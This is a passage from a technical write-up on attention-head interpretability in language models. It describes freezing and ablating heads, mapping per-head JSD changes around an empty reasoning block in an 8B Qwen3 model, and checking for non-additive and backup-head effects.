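4. Freeze every head except the selected ones. If the effect survives, it does not need the attention changes in the low-ranked heads.
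5. Repeat the tests on new texts.

The map has to show individual heads because an average can hide large changes in a few of them. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, one influential head gave 25% of its attention to the empty reasoning block. By the formula for masked attention, removing that 25% gives a JSD of 0.096 nats. Even if all 58 blocked heads (5% of the model's 1,152) changed that much, the direct changes would average only 0.005 nats over all heads.

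Testing heads in groups matters because their effects aren't additive. In the same model, the single-head effects that Zhu and colleagues measured sum to 2.5 times the full activation shift. Tests of single heads can also miss backup heads, which have little effect until a researcher ablates the heads that normally do the same job. Vaidyanathan and colleagues discuss such backups in GPT-2 small.

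A high JSD in a late layer may only result from changes in earlier layers. To check this, the researcher can freeze the earliest heads that changed and recompute the map. If a later head's JSD falls towards the control level, its attention changed because of the earlier heads. That later head may still help carry the effect to the output, so the researcher should also freeze it while leaving the earlier heads free to change.
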